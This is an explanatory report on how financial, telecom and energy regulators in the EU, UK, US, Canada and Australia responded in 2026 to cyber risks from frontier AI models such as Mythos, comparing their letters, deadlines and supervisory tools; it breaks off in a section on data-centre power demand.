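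Another imbalance is between attackers and defenders. Attackers can use a frontier model for the most skilled and laborious parts of the job, so more people can carry out complex attacks. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to keep services running while they make changes, and often have to wait for a supplier to produce a fix. Some also depend on old systems that were designed with little thought to security. The ESRB admitted that regulation is part of the problem, since banks, unlike attackers, have to test and document changes before making them, though these rules exist for good reasons.

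The third inequality is between well-resourced institutions and the rest. Security software, specialist staff and dealings with regulators don't cost proportionally less for a smaller bank, so a small bank spends a larger share of its income on the same protection or goes without. This also matters to big banks, because they are connected to the small ones. The ESRB suggested extending existing industry initiatives so that firms could defend themselves together.

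The warning is much better at describing these problems than at proposing solutions. The ESRB wrote that no fully effective framework for reducing the risk exists. It called for a coordinated response from AI developers, software makers, security firms, open-source maintainers, banks and public authorities, but did not say which of them should act first. The board promised to reassess the risk every quarter and consider further action.

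### The ECB's letter to bank chiefs

The ECB gave banks something specific to do. On 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent a letter titled *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) to the chief executives of the significant banks that the ECB supervises directly. The two bodies evidently planned this together, because the ESRB's warning, adopted on 25 June, already mentions the letter and its deadline.

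Buch did not name Mythos, and described the danger as a long-term change that did not depend on "any single tool". In the letter, she asked every bank to assess how the change affected it and to draw up an action plan. The plan had to include concrete measures, the resources for them, assigned responsibilities and a timetable.

In the short term, Buch wanted banks to speed up patching, improve their monitoring to notice intrusions sooner, and check whether they were managing their technology suppliers well enough. Banks were to start with the systems most exposed to the internet and then work inwards. An annex with more practical detail suggests, for example, that banks have a quick procedure for emergency fixes and write it into their contracts with suppliers, because a bank's own security team can't do much if a contract gives a supplier a month to install an urgent patch.

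The longer-term measures included replacing technology its makers no longer support and dividing networks into segments. Buch advised banks to assume that attackers would get through their outer defences, and therefore to practise recovering from fast, widespread attacks, including ones that use zero-day vulnerabilities or come through a supplier.

Buch told banks to deal without delay with the weaknesses supervisors had already found in inspections, targeted reviews and a 2024 cyber stress test. This may be the most useful request, although it has little to do with AI, because the ECB has a list of these weaknesses for each bank and can check whether the bank has fixed them. Checking whether a bank has prepared adequately for a new kind of attack is much harder.

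Banks had until 31 October, nearly four months, to send the plan to their Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national officials that oversees each bank. The team would discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB also promised to compare all the plans in a "horizontal analysis" and share its conclusions with the banks. This could reveal problems that no single bank can see, for instance if dozens of plans depend on quick patches from the same supplier, which could not serve all the banks at once.

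In return, the ECB postponed its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and said it would consider adjusting inspections and other work case by case. As with the American pause in cyber examinations, the aim was to leave security staff free for urgent work. But the ECB announced the delay itself, set a new date, and asked for a plan in the meantime. The delay meant five months without the usual data on banks' technology, at a time when the data would have been especially interesting.

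Buch's legal basis was the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets technology-risk duties for financial firms and provides for oversight of their critical technology suppliers. DORA already required banks to manage these risks, and the letter added a request for a written plan by a set date. Because a bank could spend four months writing the plan without patching its servers, Buch also asked for "immediate and proactive measures".

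### Advice for the rest of Europe's financial firms

The ECB's letter went only to the banks it supervises directly. Other financial firms in the EU answer mainly to national authorities. Three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets, try to keep the national authorities' work consistent. The ESAs (2026) endorsed the ESRB's warning the day it was published and promised to clarify what supervisors expected of firms.

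The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) responded on 31 July with a joint statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). It groups its advice under prevention, detection and management, and an annex lists risks with possible responses, from basic to advanced. A small firm might start with simple automated vulnerability scans, while a large one might use AI to look for vulnerabilities continuously.

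Some of this advice goes beyond patching faster. The ESAs suggested automating patches for high-risk systems first, with a way to undo any that cause trouble, and then for backup systems. Backups are easy to overlook, and one with the same flaw as the original may fail under the same attack. The ESAs also advised firms to keep their own source code confidential so that attackers can't use a model to search it for weaknesses. This doesn't protect open-source components, whose code anyone can read.

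The annex "does not establish additional requirements", and firms "may consider" the actions in it. Yet the main text says firms should set up governance structures for frontier AI risk "in all cases and without delay". How optional this is for a small insurer, for example, depends on its national supervisor, because the ESAs left each authority to set its own expectations. The statement makes it less likely that the 27 countries will interpret DORA differently, but it sets no deadline.

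### Canada and Australia

In April, Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, privately emailed bank technology chiefs and published a bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin gives Mythos as its example of a model that can find flaws, chain them together and produce exploits "at machine speed", and links to AISI's evaluation of the model.

The bulletin connects each part of its advice to principles in OSFI's existing guidelines on technology risk, operational resilience and suppliers. It follows each principle with a list of measures that institutions "can consider". A security officer can easily see which existing expectation each measure would help to meet, but the wording also lets a reluctant bank consider a measure and decide against it. OSFI set no deadline and promised only to share more information when it became available.

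OSFI gave more attention than most supervisors to what a bank should do when it can't patch in time. It recommended restricting access to the vulnerable system and separating it from others to limit the damage from a break-in. It also pointed out that suppliers might struggle to keep their services running while constantly installing fixes.

In Australia, two regulators wrote to firms within eight days of each other. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and the trustees of pension funds. Its letter of 30 April, APRA (2026), is mostly about how these firms use AI themselves, because it draws on APRA's late-2025 review of large firms. One paragraph mentions Mythos, which APRA was still discussing with the industry.

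The review was still useful because it showed what condition firms were in before Mythos arrived. APRA found that firms did not always patch quickly enough to keep up with the faster threat, that many directors lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management about AI, and that boards relied too much on presentations from the companies selling it. Few firms had tested how they would replace an important AI supplier. In blunter terms than the Canadian bulletin used, APRA said it would take stronger supervisory action against firms that failed to manage AI risks and, where appropriate, "pursue enforcement".

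The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial markets and services, followed with a letter to firms on 8 May. ASIC named Mythos in its press release but not in the letter. ASIC (2026) told firms not to "wait for perfect clarity" and listed familiar measures such as patching promptly, reviewing who has access to what, and rehearsing the response to an attack. It also asked firms to consider how they would test and approve patches if they had to install them every day.

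ASIC also asked each firm to have the letter "tabled and discussed" by its board and risk committee. The law firm Corrs argues in *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* that this turns a general warning into a documented obligation with an audit trail. "Obligation" may be too strong, since ASIC worded it as a request, beginning with "please". Still, directors who have discussed the letter can hardly claim later that they weren't warned. ASIC also reminded them of its court case against FIIG Securities, which had to pay A$2.5 million over cybersecurity failures.

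In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables for more than 380 organisations, including some suppliers they do not regulate. Over 600 people attended, and the central bank, the Treasury, the competition regulator and the national cyber agency took part or helped. On 27 August the two regulators published a summary, *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026). The Treasury meeting in Washington was about 20 weeks earlier, but it reached only a few large banks.

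According to the Australian summary, participants thought that boards should decide before an attack who may shut down a system, which services to restore first and what to tell customers, because there may be no time to argue about it during one. Some larger firms offered to share their methods with smaller ones and arranged workshops to do so. Firms that want to share commercially sensitive information may first need an exemption from competition law, and the regulators explained how to request one.

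The summary mostly reports what participants said about themselves. It has no figures on how quickly firms were patching or how many had tested their backups, so the attendance numbers show how many firms the regulators reached but not how well prepared those firms were. Participants also said that for many boards the "crystallising moment" had been Anthropic's own blog post about Mythos.

### The United Kingdom

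On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct and markets, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. It said that the hacking abilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at greater speed and lower cost. The statement did not name Mythos, but Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey had said in April that he saw major cybersecurity risks from the model, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

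The three authorities told firms to take "active steps" in governance, finding and fixing vulnerabilities, managing suppliers, protecting their systems, and recovering from attacks. They suggested that firms automate repairs where appropriate and consider whether they had suitable insurance. They added in a footnote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Much of the detailed help came from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England co-chairs with the industry body UK Finance. The group held a webinar for firms in May and published guidance in June.

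The Bank of England published its main analysis in July, in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee said three factors would decide whether attackers or defenders gained more: how much the models improve, how soon malicious users get hold of them, and how quickly firms improve their defences. It described three scenarios based on different combinations of these factors.

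- In the best case, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. The backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable, but constant patching strains firms and causes some outages.
- In an intermediate case, the large firms defend themselves well and the trouble comes through smaller suppliers, shared software, or other industries such as energy and telecoms.
- In the worst case, the models improve rapidly, attackers soon obtain them and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog grows sharply, and an attack could disrupt payments and trading across the system.

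The committee expected much more patching in all three and had some evidence that this had begun. Mozilla reported fixing 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, listed 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May update, which usually has fewer than five. These were successes for the defenders, but every customer still had to install the fixes.

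On 9 July Bailey (2026) described the Bank's plans in a letter to Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The Bank would give more weight in its cyber stress tests to attacks that hit many firms at once. It was also considering whether firms that provide critical services needed better ways to recover. One possibility was a "bare metal rebuild", which means reconstructing a system from scratch in an isolated environment. Another was a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service while the main system was down.

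These ideas could cost firms much more than anything in the May statement. They may lead to new expectations, since the Bank was preparing a consultation on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. UK Finance (2026) called this consultation the report's main commitment for the future. But in July the Bank was still considering the options and had not told any firm to build a stand-in facility.

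### Where the responses agree and differ

Singapore and Hong Kong used meetings and dedicated groups more than the other jurisdictions did. Singapore's authorities met chief executives and formed a task force, and Hong Kong's set up a task force and a testing framework. The table compares the other jurisdictions' written instruments.

| Instrument | Addressee | New duty | Deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
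| OSFI bulletin, April | Canadian financial institutions | None | None | More information when available |
| APRA letter, 30 April | Australian banks, insurers and pension trustees | None | None | Reviews of firms, possible enforcement, joint roundtables |
| ASIC letter, 8 May | Australian licensees and market participants | None in law, but a request to discuss the letter at board level | None | Joint roundtables |
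| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury statement, 15 May | UK regulated firms and market infrastructure | None | None | Supervision, industry guidance |
| ESRB warning, published 7 July | The EU in general, especially financial authorities | None | None | Reassessment every quarter |
| Buch's letter for the ECB, 7 July | Chief executives of significant euro-area banks | An action plan, under existing law | 31 October | Talks with each bank, comparison of all plans |
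| Bank of England report, July | Parliament, firms and authorities | None | None | Stress tests, consultation |
| ESAs statement, 31 July | EU financial firms and national supervisors | None | None | Further work with national supervisors |

The authorities all described frontier AI as speeding up risks that firms already faced, and nearly all asked for faster patching, closer attention to suppliers, tested recovery plans and directors who understand the problem. Several warned in the same documents that hasty patching could cause outages.

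The many "none" entries in the table are slightly misleading, because an existing duty can become more demanding when the threat grows. Corrs points out that an APRA standard requires firms to have security that matches the threats they face. Bailey made a similar point about British firms, which have to prepare for "severe but plausible" disruption. Frontier AI makes worse disruption plausible. A bank could therefore have met its obligations in March and fallen short of them in June under the same rules.

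This lets regulators respond quickly without legislation, but it leaves firms unsure how much is enough. None of the documents in the table sets a maximum number of days for installing a critical patch. There is a good argument against a single limit, since a rushed patch to a payment system may be more dangerous than a few days' delay, and a small broker can't work as fast as a global bank. But without any limit, a bank that cuts its patching time from 30 days to 25 can say it has followed the advice. The supervisor then has to judge each case, which is a reason to prefer the ECB's approach of collecting plans and comparing them.

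The authorities differed on how far banks should use AI for their own defence. OSFI warned that institutions without it could face a widening gap in capability. Buch wanted banks to assess the risks of the tools thoroughly before using them. Participants in the Australian roundtables thought defensive AI was promising but still immature, and no substitute for basic security. The authorities also disagreed about who should have access to the most capable models. Bailey considered some restriction important for managing the risk, while the ESRB worried mainly that Europeans would be left out.

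Supervisors disagreed most about how much danger the evidence showed. The ESRB wrote that frontier models could carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, and that attackers would have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. The Bank of England noted that the same AISI tests included no active defenders. A model that can take over an undefended practice network might still fail against a bank whose security team is watching. The Bank also thought defenders might, for the time being, find it easier than attackers to use frontier AI, because developers restricted access to their strongest models or released them with safeguards.

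The Bank's reading fits the evidence of early July better. The ESRB had good reasons to expect defenders to adapt slowly, but its claim of a decisive advantage also assumes that attackers can get these models. The Bank still advised firms not to assume that current limits on access would last, citing evidence that models anyone can download may be only four to eight months behind the best restricted ones.

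## How did telecom regulators respond?

In one of the Bank of England's scenarios, an AI-assisted attack reaches the banks through another industry, such as telecoms. The UK telecom regulator, Ofcom, wrote to phone and internet companies on 21 April, 14 days after the Mythos announcement and more than three weeks before the British financial authorities issued their joint statement. In November 2025, by contrast, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had withdrawn a ruling that required phone companies to secure their networks. This comparison covers only Britain and the United States, not the EU, Singapore, India, Australia or South Korea.

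### Ofcom's two letters

Natalie Black, who runs Ofcom's work on infrastructure, signed two almost identical letters. ISPreview's *Ofcom Asks UK Telecoms Providers to Assess Security Risks of Frontier AI* (2026) reprints the one to communications providers (phone and broadband companies). The other, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), went to "operators of essential services". The ones Ofcom oversees run digital infrastructure, although ISPreview took them to be power and water companies.

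Black named Mythos and cited the AI Security Institute's finding that it was "incrementally more capable" of exploiting vulnerabilities than any model the institute had tested before. She called this "a clear escalation", which seems stronger than the institute's wording, but her main point was that models would keep improving quickly. She also referred firms to the ministers' open letter from the previous week and to advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity.

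Both letters told firms to assess the risks from frontier AI and take "appropriate mitigating action" under their existing duties. This meant measures in line with the government's Telecommunications Code of Practice for communications providers, and with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework for the other firms. Black promised that Ofcom would contact firms "to take stock of progress so far" and see where they needed to do more.

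These supervisory letters were mild. Black set no deadline, requested no written plan and listed no measures of her own. A security engineer who already knew the Code would have learned mainly that Ofcom was paying attention. *UK telcos face scrutiny over AI cyber risks from Claude Mythos Preview* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that a senior Ofcom official mentioned the letters at a conference in Glasgow on 23 April. Ofcom published the one to communications providers the next day.

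### The duties behind the letters

Black could be brief because British phone companies already have detailed security duties. Ofcom's *Draft revised General statement of policy under section 105Y* explains that the Communications Act 2003 requires the companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to identify the risks of a security compromise, reduce those risks and prepare for a compromise. They must also limit the damage if one occurs. As with the banks, the measures considered appropriate can expand as the threat grows, so Ofcom did not need a new rule for Mythos.

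Regulations made in 2022 add more specific duties, including a written review of security risks at least once every 12 months. The Code of Practice describes 258 measures, with target dates from March 2024 to March 2028. Ofcom and the courts must take the Code into account, although it isn't binding. In September 2025 it applied to seven providers with turnover above £1 billion and 31 with turnover between £50 million and £1 billion. Smaller companies must obey the Act, but the government doesn't expect them to follow the Code.

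Ofcom can enforce all this. It can demand information, order a company to test its systems, interview staff, enter premises and impose fines.

Ofcom also knew about many of the companies' weaknesses. In its annual security report, which the government published a month before the Mythos announcement, Ofcom (2026) found that around half of the largest providers were likely to miss the Code's deadlines for controlling who can access which systems. More than half appeared to find it uneconomic or impractical to test the security of new equipment meaningfully before signing a contract. Ofcom also found that attackers had exploited flaws that some providers had been slow to patch, and that at least one provider had accidentally blocked legitimate traffic while defending itself against an attack. Ofcom did not consider its findings on the Code serious enough to open an investigation.

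Mythos arrived when the companies were about halfway through a security programme the government had designed for slower attackers. Even so, Black did not ask them to complete any of the Code's measures early.

It is unclear whether Ofcom carried out the stocktake that Black promised. It did check companies' written risk assessments, and on 19 June it formally asked Daisy Communications, which trades as O2 Business, for its assessments from 2024 and 2025. *Ofcom UK probe O2 Business over missing security compromise assessments* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the company could not produce any and that Ofcom opened an investigation on 27 November. Almost all the other providers had identified some risks, but many had scattered the information across several documents, and some had given too little thought to new threats and to their suppliers.

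Ofcom did not connect this work to the April letters, and the missing assessments are for years before Mythos. It also has not said that the company was attacked. But the case shows that Black's request assumed companies had already written down their security risks. A company that has never done so can't easily work out how a new AI model changes those risks.

### Nine cyber incidents in a year

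Providers have to report significant security compromises to Ofcom, so in principle it can notice when attacks become more common. In the year to September 2025 it received 625 reports, of which 616 were about accidental failures such as broken hardware and power cuts. Only nine were about cyberattacks, compared with eight the year before, and four of the nine were probably too minor to require reporting. Ofcom wrote that it was trying to find out whether such a low number "reflects reality".

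Ofcom had reason to wonder. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had been spying on telecoms networks in 80 countries. Ofcom had also found in its previous report that providers were less aware of their duty to report "pre-positioning", in which an attacker gets into a system and waits. Successful pre-positioning causes no outage, so the company may not know there is anything to report.

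Nine incidents are also too few to show whether frontier AI is making a difference. If companies reported an average of nine independent incidents a year, chance alone would produce between 4 and 15 in most years. Ofcom would need about 16 incidents in a year to be reasonably confident that something had changed, and even then the cause might be better reporting.

On 12 May Ofcom opened a consultation on new reporting thresholds, which it had planned since before the Mythos announcement. Ofcom's *Proposals to update our General Statement of Policy under section 105Y* (2026) gives more consistent reporting, especially for mobile services, as a main aim. Each mobile network had been using its own definition of a major failure. Technology's Legal Edge (2026) lists the proposed replacements, under which a mobile operator would have to report a compromise that affected any of the following:

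- at least 100,000 customers for any length of time
- at least 10,000 customers, or 25 percent of them, for eight hours
- at least 25 cell sites for two hours, or 150 for any length of time
- a single rural cell site for eight hours

These thresholds would give Ofcom a much better record of outages, which matters to a village with one mast. They would do little to reveal a hacker quietly reading messages, because no customer loses service. The proposed clarifications on pre-positioning attacks, which CMS's *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* (2026) mentions among several others, would be more useful for that purpose. Companies would still have to report any compromise with a significant effect on a network, even if it fell below every threshold.

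Ofcom's other proposal, to use assessment notices routinely, may matter more for AI-assisted attacks. Ofcom had mostly reserved these notices for escalating a case. They let Ofcom order a company to carry out tests, so it could check directly how quickly the company installs an urgent patch. The consultation closed on 4 August and Ofcom expected to publish its decision in the autumn, but none appears to have been public by early December.

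The UK government has since begun to address the lack of information about AI-assisted attacks. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that should help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details depend on later legislation and a consultation with industry.

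### Can security rules slow down the defenders?

In June, Ofcom (2026) announced in its annual AI strategy that it was asking operators how they use AI for cybersecurity and whether its rules were discouraging them from doing so. The rules require strong oversight and an understanding of how security controls work, which can be hard to reconcile with a tool that acts by itself. Suppose an AI system notices an intruder and could disconnect part of the network within seconds. Disconnecting it might stop the attack, but the system might also be wrong and cut off emergency calls. A cautious operator will have an employee approve each step, which gives the intruder more time.

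Ofcom believed that AI models were becoming more trustworthy, partly because they made things up less often, but that problems remained. In April, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had argued that AI's ability to find flaws could "ultimately be a good thing for our cyber security", The Record reported. This will be true for telecoms only if operators feel able to use AI to find flaws.

The review is sensible, but it asked only whether Ofcom's rules were too strict for defenders using AI. It could also have asked whether the Code's dates were too generous now that attackers have AI too. Ofcom published the strategy because the government had asked regulators to show how they were supporting economic growth, and in it Ofcom describes itself as having "a bias against intervention". If the barriers turn out to be misunderstandings, which Ofcom thought possible, it could remove them by explaining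 the rules better rather than relaxing them.

### The ruling the FCC withdrew

American phone companies had faced similar duties for ten months. In September 2024 the press revealed that Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies. The FCC later counted at least eight. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC responded with a ruling on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law that requires phone companies to make lawful wiretaps possible.

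Section 105 of CALEA requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "within its switching premises" happens only with lawful authorisation. The FCC reasoned that a carrier that lets hackers listen in has failed to do this, and that carriers therefore had a legal duty to secure their networks. It said they would probably need basic practices such as changing default passwords and using multifactor authentication, and that failing to patch known vulnerabilities would appear to break the law. At the same time, it proposed detailed rules that would require a wide range of communications companies to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

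On 20 November 2025 the FCC, now under chairman Brendan Carr, withdrew both the ruling and the proposed rules by two votes to one. FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives the majority's legal case, which has three main parts:

- The FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules that it has formally adopted, and it had adopted none for these duties.
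- The law covers a carrier's switching premises, but the ruling extended the duty to the entire network.
- Courts have mostly taken "interception" to mean capturing communications as they travel, whereas passwords and access controls also protect stored data.

The majority also thought the ruling was bad policy because it applied the same vague standard to carriers of every size and didn't tell them which weaknesses to fix first. The majority believed cooperation had worked better. Carriers had shared signs of the Salt Typhoon attacks with federal agencies, which could then help other carriers remove the hackers. Their trade associations reported that companies were patching faster, reviewing who had access to their systems, and sharing more information about threats. Carr added that intelligence officials had told him the ruling would discourage this kind of cooperation.

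Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that a duty to "ensure" that only authorised interceptions take place is plainly a duty to keep hackers out, and that Congress had given the FCC authority to implement it. She supported cooperation but said it was "not a substitute for obligation", because without standards nobody could tell whether a company had done enough. She had proposed addressing concerns about vagueness and a lack of public comment by consulting the public and writing clearer rules, but her colleagues declined.

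The majority has the stronger argument about the ruling itself. The words "within its switching premises" must limit the duty somehow, and Gomez quoted them without explaining how they could cover a whole network. In January 2025, the FCC had justified that broader reading by arguing that hackers can reach a well-protected switch through a badly protected office computer. The technical point is true, but the reading still stretches the text a long way.

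Gomez is more convincing when she argues that the FCC should have gone on to adopt formal rules. Doing so would have answered the objection that it had adopted none, and the proposal drew on other laws besides CALEA. The majority withdrew the proposal as "unnecessary", relying mostly on the carriers' own account of their progress. That account came from the trade associations that had asked the FCC to drop the ruling, and they said companies had taken some of the steps "where practical". The majority itself acknowledged that hackers were still exploiting some of the weaknesses Salt Typhoon had used.

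The FCC's decision mattered more after April. Salt Typhoon had got in through publicly known flaws of the kind that prompt patching fixes, and frontier models shorten the time companies have to patch. Ofcom could write to British companies to remind them of their duties. The FCC had given up its broadest claim that American carriers had such a duty, although many still had to follow state data-security laws and tell investors about serious incidents.

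A limited search found no message from the FCC to carriers about Mythos. The FCC may have contacted them privately, since it was already working directly with carriers on security. In public, it focused on companies controlled by foreign adversaries. On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, it proposed new rules on national security threats in the domestic phone network. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, justified the rules on the grounds that such companies might still be operating in the US. Excluding them would not address flaws in American companies' software.

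### What the industry told its chief executives

The most specific telecoms document about Mythos came from the GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators. Its briefing for chief executives, *Impact of AI Frontier Models on the Telecommunications Industry* (2026), explains why patching is especially hard for phone networks. Operators aim to patch a flaw in the 24 to 72 hours between its disclosure and its first use by attackers. The GSMA expected this window to shrink to minutes, which is too little time for most operators. Installing a patch can mean taking part of the network offline, and some equipment is so old that its makers no longer provide patches.

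Operators, like banks, must choose between slow and hasty patching, and the GSMA warned that this choice could lead to a penalty from a regulator. The GSMA also complained that privacy and security rules could limit operators' use of frontier models while attackers ignored such rules. Ofcom's review is meant to test this complaint. The GSMA gave no example of a rule that had stopped an operator from using these models.

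The GSMA's strongest complaint was that Anthropic had left mobile operators and their equipment makers out of Project Glasswing, so ordinary computer systems would get their fixes first. This slightly overstated the exclusion, because Cisco, which makes network equipment, was one of the launch partners. But Ericsson and Nokia, which Ofcom describes as the dominant suppliers of the core of Britain's mobile networks, were not. Operators can't repair these companies' software themselves, even if they respond promptly to a letter from Ofcom. Anthropic added communications organisations to the programme in June.

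The GSMA proposed a group of experts from mobile operators who would test models, share the flaws they found and suggest protections where no patch existed. In the meantime, it advised operators to isolate vulnerable systems and ask their suppliers whether they had access to frontier models and how quickly they could provide fixes. Chief executives could act on this advice the same day, which they couldn't do with Black's letters. But the GSMA can't enforce this advice or check whether operators follow it, and it told its members that the goal was "not to ask for new regulation".

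## How did energy regulators respond?

A limited search found no public notice about Mythos from any of the bodies that oversee the North American power grid. Energy regulators have written mostly about AI as a very large user of electricity, and hardly at all about AI as a tool for attacking the grid. For example, on 4 May 2026, 27 days after the Mythos announcement, the organisation that writes the grid's reliability standards issued its most serious kind of alert about AI data centres that suddenly stop drawing power.

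This account covers the United States and the neighbouring areas that share its standards. It does not cover Ofgem in Britain, national energy regulators in Canada, the EU or Australia, or any nuclear regulator, and they may have responded quite differently. (Ofcom's April letter to operators of essential services went to firms that run digital infrastructure, so it is no guide to what British power companies heard.)

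### Who oversees the grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the high-voltage grid in the United States. It leaves the technical rules to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the continental US, Canada and part of Mexico. A standard becomes binding in the US only when FERC approves it. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject.

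To make a standard, a NERC committee first accepts a formal request, and a drafting team writes the text. The industry then comments and votes on it, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC reviews it. Once FERC approves the standard, companies get time to comply. The vote gives power companies a say over their own rules, which helps keep out requirements that are unworkable and probably some that are merely inconvenient.

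One family of standards, Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), deals with security. It covers patching, access to systems, staff training, supplier risks and recovery from an attack, according to *Testimony of Michael Ball*, a statement to a House subcommittee (Ball, 2025). Companies on the high-voltage grid therefore had binding security duties well before Mythos.

Michael Ball runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), through which more than 1,900 member and partner organisations exchange warnings. E-ISAC is a division of NERC, and because a company might hesitate to tell its regulator about a break-in, NERC keeps the centre separate from its enforcement staff. The *Information Sharing Guide* says E-ISAC will remove details that identify a company before passing on its report, unless the company agrees to release them.

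The Department of Energy contributes money, intelligence and the expertise of its national laboratories. For example, the department and E-ISAC run a programme that collects data from devices on utilities' networks and searches it for signs of intruders. Participating companies serve more than 90 percent of American customers.

### Alerts, bulletins and calls

NERC has three levels of alert, according to NERC's *About Alerts*:

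1. An industry advisory gives information about a possible problem. A utility does not have to reply.
2. A recommendation to industry suggests specific measures. A utility must report back to NERC as the alert specifies.
3. An essential action names measures that NERC considers essential to the reliability of the grid. A utility must again report back, and NERC's board has to approve the alert before it goes out.

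Even under a Level 3 alert, a utility has to tell NERC what it is doing about the measures but does not have to carry them out. The alert is similar to the ECB's July letter to banks, which required them under existing law to reply by a set date.

NERC generally sends an alert to everyone on its lists within an hour, according to its *Who else will get this alert?*, but preparing one takes longer. Its board paper *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions to Industry* (2026) shows that on 16 April the trustees considered an alert planned for publication 18 days later.

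In emergencies, E-ISAC uses faster methods. It issues All-Points Bulletins and holds industry-wide conference calls, often within hours of a major event. Ball gave the example of the discovery of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had broken into American infrastructure. NERC has also issued alerts about software flaws, including one in Log4j, a free component found in a great many programs. A model that finds flaws in shared software poses a problem close to the kind this system already handles.

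Some of E-ISAC's services would help more than others. It sends members an automated feed of known signs of an attack, such as malicious internet addresses, which their security software can use immediately. The announcement of a new AI model provides no such signs to add to the feed. Another service looks for members' systems that are visible from the internet and run outdated software, and analysts then advise on the risks. This service would be more useful against Mythos because utilities can fix those systems before anyone attacks them.

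### What is known about Mythos and the utilities

The best evidence of an official warning comes from Michael Coe, a vice president of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities. Coe told S&P Global (2026) in July that officials had urged utility heads to talk with AI companies about the consequences for the power industry. The administration had approached the industry earlier in the year, when Anthropic, OpenAI and others seemed about to release models that could help attackers or defenders in a cyberattack.

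The approach could have been an early warning, but the article gives no date for it, so readers cannot calculate a response lag or tell whether it came before 7 April. The article also does not identify the officials, and it is unclear how many utilities took part or what the officials advised.

E-ISAC may also have warned its members about Mythos. Outsiders would not necessarily see such a warning, because E-ISAC posts its bulletins on a secure portal and NERC's security alerts can contain sensitive information. The lack of a public notice is therefore weak evidence that utilities heard nothing, though it more strongly suggests that small suppliers and others outside these channels had no official power-sector advice.

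A week after the announcement, the Department of Energy published a post about a different AI security problem. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes a place where utilities can test whether attackers could manipulate the AI models that utilities use. The post does not mention Mythos, and testing a utility's forecasting model would not show whether Mythos could break into the utility's control room.

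The department later became more interested in using AI defensively. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that officials think AI is helping to find vulnerabilities in the grid. The department also paid for a programme in which Coe's association assesses the cybersecurity of local utilities. The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, announced on 14 July, was meant to help utilities too.

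The association has published its own advice. Denaburg, who manages cybersecurity programmes there, warned utilities about the need to patch faster, much as financial supervisors warned banks. Denaburg thought that, for now, AI-assisted attacks on industrial equipment were more likely to set off alarms or fail than to damage the physical grid, but was more worried that less skilled attackers could now write malware for such equipment. Writing it used to require knowledge of obscure protocols and the particular site.

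AI companies hosted or spoke at the best-documented meetings about AI and grid security. OpenAI hosted security chiefs from a dozen large utilities in July, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to executives at the annual meeting of the Edison Electric Institute, an industry association. In the Politico article *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, Mak (2026) reports that Altman explained how OpenAI tries to prevent misuse of its models and offered the company's cybersecurity services. The article mentions no regulator at any of the meetings. Mak also reports that OpenAI was facing revelations about its own products' role in a large cyberattack.

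John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, told Politico that utilities, unlike big banks, "cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology". OpenAI was selling the technology, but regulators do limit which costs a utility can recover from its customers, and a utility may hesitate to hire more security staff if it might have to absorb the expense. An energy regulator could therefore speed up patching by making clear that it will let utilities recover such costs, without issuing any warning about AI.

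A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share signs of cyberattacks with each other and the government, but it was due to expire in December 2026. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might tell it not to disclose an attack that other utilities need to know about. Electric utilities were among the industries asking Congress to renew the law (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Ball had made the same request a year earlier.

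### Data centres that switch themselves off

Energy regulators responded much more forcefully and openly to AI's electricity use. Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from moment to moment. When a large customer disconnects without warning, the excess power raises voltage and frequency, and operators have to correct the imbalance quickly. An aluminium smelter changes its consumption slowly enough for them to react, but a data centre can disconnect in a fraction of a second because its protective equipment may switch it to backup power when the voltage dips.

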